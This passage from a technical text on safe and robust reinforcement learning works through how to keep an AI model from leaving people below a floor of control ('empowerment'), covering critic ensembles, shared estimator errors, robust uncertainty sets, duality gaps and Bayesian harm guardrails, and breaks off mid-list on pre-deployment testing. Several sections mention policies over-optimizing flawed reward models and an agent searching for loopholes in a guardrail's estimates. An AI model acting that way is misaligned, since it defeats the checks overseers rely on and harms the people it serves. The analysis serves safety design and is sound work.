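During training, the margin has to influence both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ. CAL, the 2024 algorithm by Wu and colleagues, does this for costs. Since a cost corresponds to a shortfall in empowerment, it adds the margin instead of subtracting it. CAL repeats these steps:

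1. The agent acts, and the algorithm stores each state, action, reward, cost and next state.
2. An ensemble of four or six cost critics learns from the stored data. The critics have the same design but different starting weights.
3. The algorithm calculates the pessimistic cost, which is the critics' mean plus k standard deviations. Wu and colleagues set k to 0.5 for all tasks except one, where it was 0.8.
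4. It adjusts the policy to increase reward and reduce the pessimistic cost.
5. It raises λ if the pessimistic cost is over the limit and lowers λ if it is under.

In step 4, CAL does not weight the cost by λ itself, because λ changes slowly and training would tend to swing back and forth across the limit. For an empowerment floor, the weight that CAL uses instead would be

max(0, λ + w (τ − pessimistic estimate))

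where w is a positive constant. With λ = 0.6 and w = 10, a policy whose pessimistic estimate is 0.1 bits below the floor gets a weight of 1.6, so the next update pushes it back strongly. At 0.1 bits above the floor the weight is zero, and the update pursues only reward. When Wu and colleagues set w to zero, both reward and cost oscillated severely.

This stability also shrinks the margin, because a stable policy collects more data about its own behaviour. The critics' estimates then move closer together, and the pessimistic cost approaches the true one. In the tests, CAL earned about as much reward as the best methods that learn only from the current policy's data, with far fewer samples. A larger k generally lowered costs, but too large a k limited reward. The size of the ensemble mattered less, although more critics helped in a harder navigation task.

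Wu and colleagues also used CAL to set bids for 47,244 advertisers on a real advertising platform, with a minimum return on investment as the constraint for each advertiser. The policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, advertisers' total payments, which served as the reward, were 226 on a normalized scale, and CAL violated 17.3% of the constraints. The best of the four other methods reached a reward of 96 and violated 19.5%.

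A k of 0.5 is small compared with the values in the previous calculations, and in the 100-plan example it would leave a selected risk of 46%. CAL can use such a small margin partly because training corrects its critics. If they underestimate the cost of an action, the policy tries that action, the simulator returns the actual cost, and the critics learn from it. Even with this correction, the pessimistic cost did not exceed the true cost early in training in one navigation task where costs were rare. An empowerment estimator can't be corrected this way because it never receives the true value.

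### Remembering where violations happened

Gao and colleagues' algorithm, MICE, raises cost estimates only near states that have already proved unsafe. It stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in this memory. The similarity to a stored state at distance l is

K = 0.001 / (l² + 0.001)

and the extra cost is the square root of the sum of the ten similarities, which the algorithm then rescales. If only one stored state is nearby, the extra cost before rescaling is 1 at distance zero and 0.3 at a distance of 0.1.

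The extra cost enters the critic's training target with a weight β. After each update, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate with the costs that actually followed in sampled episodes:

new β = max(0, γⁿ (β − α × (estimate − actual cost) / extra cost))

Here α is the step size, γ the discount factor and n the number of updates so far. An estimate that is too low raises β, and one that is too high lowers it. If β = 0.5, α = 0.1, the extra cost is 1 and the estimate is 2 too low, β rises to 0.7 before the algorithm multiplies it by γⁿ. That factor shrinks the extra cost over time, as Gao and colleagues' proof of convergence requires. MICE also limits how far each update can move the policy, so that the stored states remain relevant.

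In four simulated running tasks with a cost limit of 25, MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. It was as safe as two methods designed for zero violations and earned more reward. Gao and colleagues also tested replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants reduced reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3. A larger uniform margin is therefore not always safer during training than a smaller one, and neither matched a correction aimed at known problem areas.

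For an empowerment floor, the memory would have to contain situations in which a person actually had too little control. If the estimator selects what to store, it will never store situations where it overestimates the person's control. Gao and colleagues suggest that when costs are noisy, the algorithm could store a state if its expected total cost is high, since a sum over many steps is less sensitive to one bad reading. This would help with random errors, but not with an estimator that makes the same mistake at every step. A designer would need labels from another source, such as people who tried to change a booking and couldn't.

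### Quantiles and tail risk

Two algorithms from 2026 learn the distribution of total cost instead of only its mean. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, in which several critics each predict a range of quantiles of this distribution, such as the median. The algorithm pools the predictions and can discard the lowest, which counteracts underestimation. It also uses the spread between critics to help decide where to explore, subject to a limit on the cost of exploring.

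Li and colleagues trained each method once on three simulated driving tasks and tested it in 2,000 episodes per task. The share of goals reached in the table is 100% minus the shares of collisions, other violations and timeouts. This assumes that no episode had more than one of these outcomes.

| Task | Test collisions, CAL | Test collisions, COX-Q | Goals reached, CAL | Goals reached, COX-Q | Unsafe events in training, CAL | Unsafe events in training, COX-Q |
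|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 | 99 | 90.3% | 94.9% | 1,544 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | 23 | 12 | 98.8% | 99.3% | 739 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 36 | 21 | 97.4% | 98.7% | 1,675 | 1,794 |

COX-Q roughly halved CAL's collisions and reached more goals, but it had more unsafe events while learning. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CAL, which ran with one update per step instead of its usual 20. Neither method met the cost limit of 0.01. Even at the intersection, COX-Q had 14 unsafe episodes at a cost of 10 each, for an average of 0.07 per episode before discounting. Another method with the same type of critics had 97 collisions when overtaking, but it ran out of time in 887 episodes, so its low collision count came partly from not finishing the task.

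*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) limits tail risk, the average cost over the worst share of episodes. For a floor, this would mean, for example, requiring average empowerment of at least τ in the worst 10% of episodes. This constraint addresses a different kind of uncertainty from an ensemble margin. If all the critics give the same estimate, that one conversation in ten leaves the person with no control, the ensemble adds no margin, but the policy still fails the tail constraint.

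Rare events are also harder to estimate. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in the average of the worst share ε is at most

δ / √ε

where δ is now the typical error of the estimated quantiles. If δ is 0.1 bits, the error is at most 0.2 bits for the worst 25% of episodes but can be up to 1 bit for the worst 1%.

Their algorithm, SL-SAC, updates λ from the costs of recent episodes instead of from the critic's estimate, so a critic that underestimates costs cannot directly relax the penalty. The table compares SL-SAC with whichever of five other methods earned the most reward while keeping its average cost within the limit of 25.

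| Simulated task | SL-SAC: reward, cost | Best other method within the limit: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant running | 3,104, 3.6 | 2,846, 10.6 |
| Walker running | 3,004, 5.1 | 2,873, 23.6 |
| Car reaching goals | 22.2, 10.1 | 23.9, 21.5 |
| Point robot circling | 46.7, 19.2 | 69.6, 4.0 |

SL-SAC had the lowest cost in seven of ten tasks, but in the circling task another method was safer and earned more reward. In a hopping task, SL-SAC's cost averaged 12.5 with a spread of 23.4, so some results must have been over the limit. In a driving simulator, no method kept its cost within the limit of 0.1.

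Without a record of actual empowerment, an assistant would have to base this update of λ on a second estimator, which might share the errors of the one used in training.

### What disagreement misses

An ensemble's spread measures only the errors that differ between members. Afrin and Shihab separate each member's error into a part that all J members share and an independent part of its own:

variance of the mean's error = Var(shared) + Var(own) / J

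average squared disagreement = ((J − 1) / J) × Var(own)

The shared error does not affect disagreement at all, and averaging more members does not reduce it.

Suppose five empowerment estimators share an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.15 bits. Their estimates differ by a standard deviation of about 0.15 bits, so the designer subtracts 0.30 bits from the mean as a two-deviation margin. But the mean is typically off by √(0.2² + 0.15²/5) ≈ 0.21 bits, so the margin covers only about 1.4 standard deviations of the mean's error. A plan just below the floor passes 7.8% of the time instead of the expected 2.3%. Adding more estimators could raise the margin to at most 1.5 standard deviations. Without the shared error, the mean would typically be off by only 0.07 bits, and the same margin would cover 4.5 standard deviations.

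The members' outputs are not enough to determine which case applies. If five estimators all return 3.4 bits, the person may have 3.4 bits, or may have 2.8 with every estimator 0.6 too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting a shared error requires an outside reference or further assumptions. In the earlier example where the assistant logs the person's choice of hotel but always books the same one, five decoders that read the log would all return 2 bits, even though the person has no control over the booking.

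Errors in an imperfect reference look like errors that the whole ensemble shares. If the reference is typically off by 0.3 bits, the ensemble mean in the example appears to be off by 0.37 bits instead of 0.21. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two references with independent errors. For each plan, the designer subtracts each reference from the ensemble mean and multiplies the two differences. Once any constant offsets are removed, the average product is the variance of the ensemble's own error, 0.0445 in this case, because the references' errors cancel out. The references should work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separately trained judge, since similar models may share errors.

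### Which kinds of diversity help

The best evidence about shared errors comes from preference models, also called reward models. At each of three model sizes, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For example, the largest had an accuracy of 71.4% on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

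Models from the same pretraining run were more alike, and they tended to overrate the responses that the others scored highest. As a result, ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in later training, and both did better than single models. Similar test scores and a large number of members trained from one starting point are therefore both poor evidence that an ensemble has enough variety.

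Even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent some failures. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality. All the reward models made similar errors about format and length, so averaging their scores did not help.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble of n reward models grows, the trained policy approaches the best policy for their average reward at a rate of 1/√n. If that average is biased, training converges to the best policy for the biased reward. Afrin and Shihab tested their own theory in simulations and on models from three families, and found that disagreement has limits as a warning sign when the search becomes more intense.

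Varying only the random seed would probably not be enough for an empowerment ensemble, because decoders trained on the same records, with the same mistaken model of the person, would share the errors that matter most. Combining different methods, such as a decoder and a reachable-option model, should give more independent errors, though the studies above did not test this for empowerment. The designer would also need to put the estimates on the same scale. Eisenstein and colleagues had to do this for reward models, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the training objective. Some contrastive empowerment estimates have similar offsets, which would inflate the disagreement between estimators or, if shared, not show up in it.

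More varied training can also backfire. Keswani and colleagues added random noise to the training of their reward critics to keep them from becoming identical, which improved rewards and made costs less variable. But the same noise made their cost critic unstable and led to constraint violations. Li and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk in COX-Q, that pooling the quantiles may make the critics too similar in unfamiliar situations.

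### Staying near the data

Optimization makes shared errors more harmful than their average size suggests. Suppose 100 plans leave the person equally empowered, and the optimizer picks the one with the highest mean estimate from the five estimators above. That estimate is on average 0.53 bits too high, and about 90% of the excess is shared error. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimators disagree no more about this plan than about any other. Subtracting a multiple of the disagreement does not solve the problem, because it favours plans on which the estimators agree, even if they are all wrong.

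A designer can limit this by keeping the assistant's behaviour close to the behaviour that produced the estimator's training data. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. Suppose that, under the original behaviour, the errors average zero and are normal with a standard deviation of σ. A standard inequality from information theory then says that under any behaviour within a divergence of D nats, the average overstatement is at most

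σ √(2D)

With σ = 0.21 bits, the inequality gives 0.21 bits at D = 0.5 and 0.42 bits at D = 2. Because σ includes the error that the estimators share, limiting divergence works where relying on their disagreement fails. Eisenstein and colleagues note that picking the best of n samples has a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for 100 samples. The inequality then gives 0.57 bits, close to the 0.53 in the example. A limit on divergence therefore acts much like a limit on how many plans the optimizer can search.

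Keeping the assistant close to familiar behaviour does not correct the estimator's existing errors on that behaviour, and it also limits changes that would help people. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a penalty on divergence and an ensemble of reward models complement each other. With a weak penalty, the reward models disagreed more as training went on, particularly those from different pretraining runs.

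*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches for agents that learn only from a fixed set of records. Its method, DRCORL, first trains a model to imitate the behaviour in the records. It then trains a new policy for reward, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation model, and compares an ensemble's mean cost estimate plus k standard deviations with the cost limit. When this total is well below the limit, DRCORL updates the policy only to increase reward, and when it is well above, only to reduce cost. In between, each update combines both aims and removes the parts that conflict.

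The table gives normalized rewards and costs for four running tasks, where a cost below 1 is within the limit.

| Simulated task | Imitation alone: reward, cost | DRCORL: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99, 4.36 | 0.88, 0.89 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.98, 19.04 | 0.86, 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.76, 12.14 | 0.68, 0.79 |
| Walker | 0.78, 5.38 | 0.74, 0.30 |

Imitating the records broke the limit in every task, so closeness to the data could not have made DRCORL safe without the cost constraint. Guo and colleagues prove a bound on how much a policy's cost can exceed that of the recorded behaviour, given how far the policy diverges from it, but the bound is loose. If the cost of each step is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 10, yet the bound allows an increase of 14 at a divergence of only 0.01 nats.

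Keeping a new assistant close to the one in the records also makes the empowerment estimator less likely to be out of date, because the link between the person's actions and their results stays mostly unchanged. The designer has to measure the distance from the recorded assistant, because if each version only has to stay close to the previous one, many small updates can take the assistant far from the data, unless the designer also collects new records and retrains the estimator between updates.

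## Requiring the floor to hold under every plausible model

Several estimators can agree on an overestimate because they share a mistaken assumption, such as how often the assistant misreads instructions. Instead of subtracting a margin for disagreement, a designer can collect the models of the world that the evidence leaves open and require the floor to hold under all of them. This collection is the uncertainty set 𝒫, and the resulting problem is a robust CMDP:

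maximize [min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)] subject to [min over P in 𝒫 of E(π, P)] ≥ τ

Each model P gives the probability of every next state for each combination of actions by the person and the assistant. R(π, P) and E(π, P) are the reward and the empowerment that the policy π would produce if P were true. The model that gives the lowest reward can differ from the one that gives the lowest empowerment. For example, reward may be lowest if a booking site is slow, while empowerment may be lowest if the site ignores cancellations.

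### Building the uncertainty set

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes how to build the set of plausible models from data. The designer starts from the observed frequency of each transition and includes every model whose probabilities lie within a chosen distance of those frequencies. The distance can be smaller for transitions with more observations.

The set of plausible models has to cover all the probabilities at once, so it is larger than a single confidence interval would suggest. With 100 observations, Hoeffding's inequality puts one probability within 0.14 of its observed frequency at 95% confidence. With 1,000 probabilities and 100 observations of each, that distance grows to 0.23, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 2,100 observations per probability.

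In return, the designer gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the optimizer finds a policy. If the set contains the true model, every policy does at least as well in reality as in its worst case across the set. The guarantee is therefore at least as likely to hold as the set is to contain the true model. With a 95% confidence region, the risk that the selected policy falls below the floor is at most 5%, if the designer calculates the worst case correctly. A margin that covers 95% of random plans gives no such limit for the plan the optimizer selects.

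A contamination set needs less data. At each step the world follows the estimated model with probability 1 − δ, and with probability δ anything can happen. For a quantity that adds up over time, the worst-case expected future value is then

(1 − δ) × (value under the estimated model) + δ × (value of the worst state)

Even a small δ matters in long episodes. With δ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the worst case has a 63% chance of occurring at least once.

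The set can also be a short list of models, such as one in which cancellations always work and another in which they fail after a deadline. The designer calculates empowerment under each model and compares the lowest figure with τ.

Most algorithms need the set to be rectangular, which means that the transition probabilities in one state can take any of their allowed values regardless of the values in other states. This lets the algorithm find the worst case one state at a time. Without rectangularity, finding the worst case for even a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm always does it in polynomial time. The problem can also be hard for rectangular sets. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) proves that evaluating a policy is fast when the set limits either the total change in the probabilities or the largest single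 change, but gives hardness results for some other distance measures.

A rectangular set also includes combinations of probabilities that cannot occur together. Suppose a booking passes through two screens, and one unknown setting makes the first work with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The booking succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.21. A rectangular set allows each screen to work with probability 0.3 at the same time, so its worst case is 0.09.

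### Guaranteed empowerment as a channel capacity

Convexity makes the worst case for empowerment easier to find. If the action distribution is fixed, mutual information is convex in the channel, meaning that an average of two channels carries at most the average of their information. If the set of plausible channels is also convex (it contains every average of its members), an algorithm that lowers the information until no small change lowers it further has found the true minimum.

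Letting the person choose the best action distribution gives

guaranteed empowerment = max over p(a) of [min over P in 𝒫 of I(A; S′ | s)]

Information theorists call this the compound-channel capacity, the rate at which a sender can communicate reliably when they know only that the channel belongs to a given set. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Shannon Limits using the Wasserstein Distance* (2024) credits the formula to Blackwell.

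Suppose a person gives one of two instructions, and the assistant misreads either one 10% of the time. If the person gives both equally often, the outcome carries

1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty that an error rate of e creates. If the error rate may be anywhere from 10% to 20%, the guaranteed value is 1 − h(0.2) = 0.28 bits. A floor of 0.4 bits therefore passes under the nominal model and fails under the robust one.

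To pass, the designer would have to show that the error rate is at most 14.6%. If 10% of test instructions go wrong, the designer would need about 700 tests to show this with 95% confidence using Hoeffding's inequality. After 100 tests, the error rate could still be as high as 22%, and the guaranteed value would be 0.24 bits.

In this example, the person doesn't need to know the error rate, because giving both instructions equally often is best whatever the rate is. In other cases, knowing which model is true matters. Suppose four buttons form two pairs. Under one model, one button in the left pair turns a lamp on and the other turns it off, while either button in the right pair sets it at random. Under the other model, the pairs swap roles. A person who knows which model is true has 1 bit of empowerment. Someone who doesn't know does best by dividing their presses equally between the pairs,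 which leaves 0.5 bits.

Taking the lowest capacity over the models gives 1 bit here, and the compound formula gives 0.5. *A General Formula for Compound Channel Capacity* (Loyka and Charalambous, 2016) explains that the compound capacity never exceeds the capacity of the worst channel, and that the two are equal if the worst channel is a degraded copy of all the others. That is true of the misread instructions, because a 10% error rate followed by reversing 12.5% of the instructions at random gives a 20% error rate. A designer who takes the minimum of the empowerment calculated under each model may therefore overstate what a person can do before they learn which model is true.

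Loyka and Charalambous also assume that the receiver knows the channel. For the lamp whose wiring may be straight or reversed, the formula gives 1 bit, although a person who doesn't know the wiring can't reliably turn the lamp on with their first press. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (2020) uses the same pair of channels. A standard decoder with one fixed rule for both channels gets no information through, while a decoder that adapts gets the full bit per use. So the person gets the guaranteed 1 bit only if the wiring stays the same long enough for them to learn it.

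If the wiring can change before every press, the worst case is a fair coin toss, which leaves the person with no control. The same thing happens if the designer makes the set of models convex by adding all the averages of the two models. For a short list of models, checking each one separately is better.

The Gaussian channel model allows a similar calculation. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Shannon Limits using the Wasserstein Distance* lets the noise have any distribution within a certain distance of the estimated one, where distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the earlier example with one direction of action, a distance of one standard deviation means the noise can have up to four times its estimated variance, so the guaranteed value is 1.12 bits instead of 2.

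The calculation is harder over several steps because the probability of each outcome is a sum of products of one-step probabilities. A convex set of one-step models therefore need not produce a convex set of channels, and an algorithm may stop at a local minimum and overstate the guarantee. Enclosing the channels in a larger convex set avoids this error but can lower the guaranteed value, to zero in the lamp's case.

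### The world, the person and the states they reach

For effective empowerment, the designer also has to allow for uncertainty about how the person behaves. Mutual information is concave in the action distribution, so its lowest value lies at an extreme of the allowed range. If the person gives the more common of two instructions between 50% and 90% of the time, the designer only has to check the mutual information at 50% and 90%.

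| | Assistant misreads 10% | Assistant misreads 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives both instructions equally often | 0.53 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Person gives one instruction 90% of the time | 0.21 bits | 0.10 bits |

Either kind of uncertainty alone is enough to violate a floor of 0.4 bits. If the assistant changes how people behave, the range has to include their later behaviour too. A floor on empowerment itself avoids this problem because empowerment is a maximum over action distributions, so it doesn't depend on the person's habits.

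Whether a floor on average empowerment is met also depends on how often the person reaches each state. Suppose they have 2 bits of empowerment in most states but none when a booking is locked. If a booking is locked in 20% of the states they pass through, the average is 1.6 bits, which satisfies a floor of 1.5. At 30%, the average is 1.4 bits, which is below the floor, although the empowerment in each state has not changed.

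Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the worst moment of an episode instead of the total. This seems closer to a floor that must hold in every state, but their training method replaces the worst moment with an easier quantity. For an episode of fixed length, it is

peak(s) = max(cost now, expected peak from the next state)

The expected value on the right can stay within the limit even when rare episodes exceed it. Suppose the limit on the shortfall in empowerment is 0.8 bits and the current shortfall is 0.2 bits. The next state is the last, and its shortfall is 2 bits with probability 10% and 0.2 bits otherwise. The expected peak is 0.38 bits, so the policy passes, even though one episode in ten ends with a shortfall of 2 bits. The formula gives the actual peak shortfall when everything is deterministic.

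### Why a multiplier can miss the best policy

In an ordinary CMDP, an algorithm can combine the reward and the constrained quantity into one weighted total and maximize it under a single model. In a robust CMDP, the reward and the constrained quantity each have their own worst model. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) shows that the visiting frequencies policies produce under their worst models need not form a convex set, so the usual proof of strong duality fails. Strong duality means that searching over multipliers finds the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly.

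*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which duality fails. Adapted to an assistant, the example is a choice between continuing to work alone, which earns 1 per step, and trying to give the person a turn. An attempt succeeds with a probability somewhere between 25% and 75%, and after one turn control returns to the assistant. Each step counts half as much as the one before. The constraint requires the person's turns to add up to at least 1/9 in the worst case.

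The best policy that uses the same probabilities at every step tries to hand over 47% of the time. It earns a guaranteed reward of 1.70 and meets the constraint exactly, but no multiplier λ gives it the highest weighted total. When λ is below about 2.45, the assistant maximizes the total by never handing over, which earns 2 and gives the person nothing. When λ is higher, it maximizes the total by always trying to hand over, which earns only 1.45 and gives the person twice the required amount. At the threshold these two policies tie, and both have a higher weighted total than the 47% policy.

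The best weighted total at that multiplier is 1.727, so the duality gap is 0.027. Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22, but they calculate it for a required total of 1, which no policy can meet because the highest guaranteed total is 2/9.

As Ma and colleagues note, earlier work restored duality by letting the agent pick a policy at random at the start of each episode. In this example, a coin toss between the two extremes earns 1.727 and meets the constraint on average. However, the person gets no turn in half of the episodes, so this method fails if the floor has to hold in each one.

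The standard duality proof does not apply to a floor on empowerment, because empowerment depends on the assistant's whole policy. Model uncertainty and a limit on the worst moment are two more reasons the proof fails. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that a limit on the worst moment can produce a duality gap even when the model is known.

### Training with and without a multiplier

Wang and colleagues use a multiplier anyway. Their robust primal-dual method repeats three steps:

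1. The algorithm estimates the worst-case reward and the worst-case constrained total of the current policy.
2. It updates λ in the usual way, but keeps it under a fixed cap and shrinks it slightly, which makes training more stable.
3. It adjusts the policy to increase the worst-case reward plus λ times the worst-case total.

Two earlier methods also calculated worst-case values, but they updated the policy as if the worst model would stay the same when the policy changed. Wang and colleagues' update accounts for changes in the worst model. With a contamination set, their algorithm also replaces the minimum over states with a smooth approximation, because the exact minimum has no usable gradient where two states tie.

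The method converges to a point where small changes to the policy or to λ bring no improvement. The policy at that point may be far from the best one. If λ stays below its cap, the policy violates the constraint by at most 2ε after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁴. Halving the permitted violation therefore takes 16 times as many updates.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems, a frozen lake with holes and a taxi task, with δ set to 0.2 and 0.3. It met the worst-case constraint and earned more reward than the earlier kind of method. A non-robust version earned even more, but only by violating the constraint. The constrained quantity was mostly random numbers assigned to states and actions, so these tests check the optimization but provide little evidence about real hazards.

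Ma and colleagues' method, RRPO, has no multiplier. At each update it evaluates the policy under the worst case and then does one of three things:

- If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, the algorithm updates it only to improve that constraint.
- If the policy meets the constraints but earns clearly less than the best acceptable policy so far, the algorithm updates it only to improve reward.
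- Otherwise, the algorithm saves the policy and makes its reward the new standard to match.

The published pseudocode lists no policy update for the last case, so an implementation would need a reward update there to keep improving. At the end, the algorithm returns the best policy it saved. CRPO, an older method, picks one of its acceptable policies at random, and its results varied much more in a test on a simulated running robot.

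RRPO's guarantee becomes weaker as the uncertainty set grows. After T updates, both the lost reward and the permitted violation are at most

(a constant) / √T + (a constant) × c

where c is the largest difference between any two models in the set. More training shrinks only the first term. Ma and colleagues left the second term out of an earlier version and added it after reviewers found an error in the proof. A designer who enlarges the set to be safer thus also increases the violation that the theorem permits. The proof also assumes that every policy has some minimum chance of visiting every state, including states that a designer would want people never to reach.

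In a small grid, the agent could take a short path past dangerous squares or a longer, safer one. When trained without slippery ground, RRPO learned the longer path, while CRPO, a non-robust method, learned the short one, which risks violating the constraint when the ground is slippery. In a task where a car climbs a hill under a speed limit, RRPO broke the limit much less often than the non-robust method when gravity was 20% stronger than in training. On a running robot, RRPO earned more reward than a robust method with a multiplier while staying within an energy limit. None of these tests involved empowerment, and in each one the designers knew roughly how the environment might change.

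*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) later gave another method without a multiplier, this time for long-run averages. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, show that the best policy may need memory, even when the set of models is rectangular. The right final action can depend on how much of the required total the agent has already collected, so their algorithm adds the remaining amount to the state. Because the floor applies only to the total, an assistant could meet it by giving the person plenty of control early on and none at the end.

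Ganguly and Ghosh also show that a policy with memory can meet a constraint if the unknown model stays fixed for the episode, but violate it if the model can change in response to earlier events. They guard against the changing model, which also covers the fixed one. The number of samples their method needs grows with the fifth power of the episode's length, so an episode twice as long needs 32 times as many.

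For limits on the worst moment, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues minimize either the worst-case loss of reward, divided by a constant β, or the amount by which the worst moment exceeds its limit, whichever is larger. If β is large enough, any violation greater than ε outweighs even the greatest possible loss of reward. For a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, β must be at least 1,000. The best solution then exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much as the best policy that stays within the limit.

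### Weighing models by the evidence

An uncertainty set treats all its members alike, however unlikely some are. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each theory of the world a probability and updates it as data arrive. A guardrail finds the highest probability of harm that any still-plausible theory assigns to a proposed action, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit. Harm can be any yes-or-no event, such as leaving a person below their empowerment floor.

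To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by their current probability. It keeps a theory if the theory's probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the following example, α is 0.05.

| Theory | Current probability | Minimum to stay in the set | Predicted chance of breaking the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.030 | 1% |
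| B | 0.30 | 0.045 | 2% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.049 | 30% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.050 | 90% |

The guardrail keeps theories A, B and C, so it puts the risk at 30%. Averaging over all four theories gives 5.4%. With a limit of 10%, the guardrail would block the action, while a rule using the average would allow it.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest predicted risk in the set is never below the true risk. This holds at all times and for all actions, so an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept cannot break the bound. The proof rests on how the true theory's probability behaves as data arrive. Misleading data can lower it, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, the true theory remains in the set.

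The condition can require a very small α. If the four theories started with equal probability and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.0125. Theory D then stays in the set and the risk estimate rises to 90%. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below 0.00000005. Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require choosing a set, but in the example that bound is 1.92, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

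They tested the guardrails over 10,000 episodes of a game with ten possible actions. Ten unknown yes-or-no values determined each action's average reward, so there were 1,024 theories. The game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high, and each episode lasted at most 25 steps.

With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories, and sometimes led to both less reward and more explosions than averaging did. The theorem holds, but it gives a 95% guarantee in this game only when α is below 0.00005, a setting so cautious that the agent can do little.

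The risk limit for each action also has to be far lower than the total risk considered acceptable. At a limit of 10%, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Keeping the total risk over those 25 actions below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per action.

Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to calculate the probabilities of theories in a realistic world. They expect to use neural networks for this, and ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the network's estimates. The bound does not cover errors in these estimates, so an agent could still exploit them.

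### When the true model is missing

Both approaches assume that the true model is among those considered. Suppose the floor is 0.25 bits and the designer allows for the assistant misreading 10% to 20% of instructions, but the real rate is 30%. The robust constraint is met because empowerment is at least 0.28 bits under every model considered, but the person's actual empowerment is only 0.12 bits.

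A Bayesian guardrail fails in the same way if its only theories are error rates of 10%, 15% and 20%. After 300 errors in 1,000 instructions, it assigns nearly all the probability to the 20% theory, which is closest to the true rate. The floor holds under that theory, so the guardrail detects no risk, and more data would only shift more probability to 20%.

In this case the designer can find the problem by checking whether the leading theory fits the data. It predicts about 200 errors with a standard deviation of 12.6, so 300 errors are almost eight standard deviations too many. The theories' probabilities don't reveal the poor fit because they only measure how plausible each theory is relative to the others.

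Checking how well a model fits the records does not help if the records contain no sign of the problem. Suppose a new version of the assistant books hotels through an agency that ignores cancellations, but all the records come from direct bookings. A model in which cancellations always work would fit those records perfectly.

Contamination protects against some unforeseen problems. If the assistant misreads 10% of instructions, allowing anything to happen to another 10% lowers the guaranteed value from 0.53 bits to 0.30. But contamination doesn't protect against an agency that ignores every cancellation, unless δ is so large that the guarantee is worthless.

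A designer using the Bayesian method can add a theory that makes the same predictions as the leading one for direct bookings but predicts that the agency will ignore cancellations. Direct bookings can't change the relative probability of the two theories, so if the new theory starts at 1% and the leading one at 99%, the new theory stays at 1% and remains in the set for any α up to 0.01. The guardrail then blocks bookings through the agency until someone tests whether the agency accepts cancellations.

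Bengio and colleagues use the same idea for faulty records. One theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether the system records it, and the data cannot distinguish the two while the recording works. A small enough α keeps both theories in consideration. For the assistant that logs the person's choice of hotel but always books the same one, the designer would need one theory about the log and another about the booking. This approach works only if someone has thought of the failure. A theory that every untested action removes the person's control would cover failures nobody has thought of, but the guardrail would then block every new action.

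## Testing the trained assistant before it is used

An assistant trained with margins, ensembles or worst-case models can still break its empowerment floor for a reason nobody foresaw. A test of the finished assistant can reveal the failure anyway, as long as the test does not repeat the estimator's mistakes. It has five steps:

1. The designer freezes the assistant, including its prompts, memory and tools, and writes down the floor τ, the number of test episodes and the confidence level.
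2. People or simulated users work with the frozen assistant in new episodes. Older records won't do, because a person's empowerment depends on the assistant they are using.
3. The designer measures empowerment by a method that training never used.
4. From these measurements, the designer computes a lower confidence bound on empowerment.
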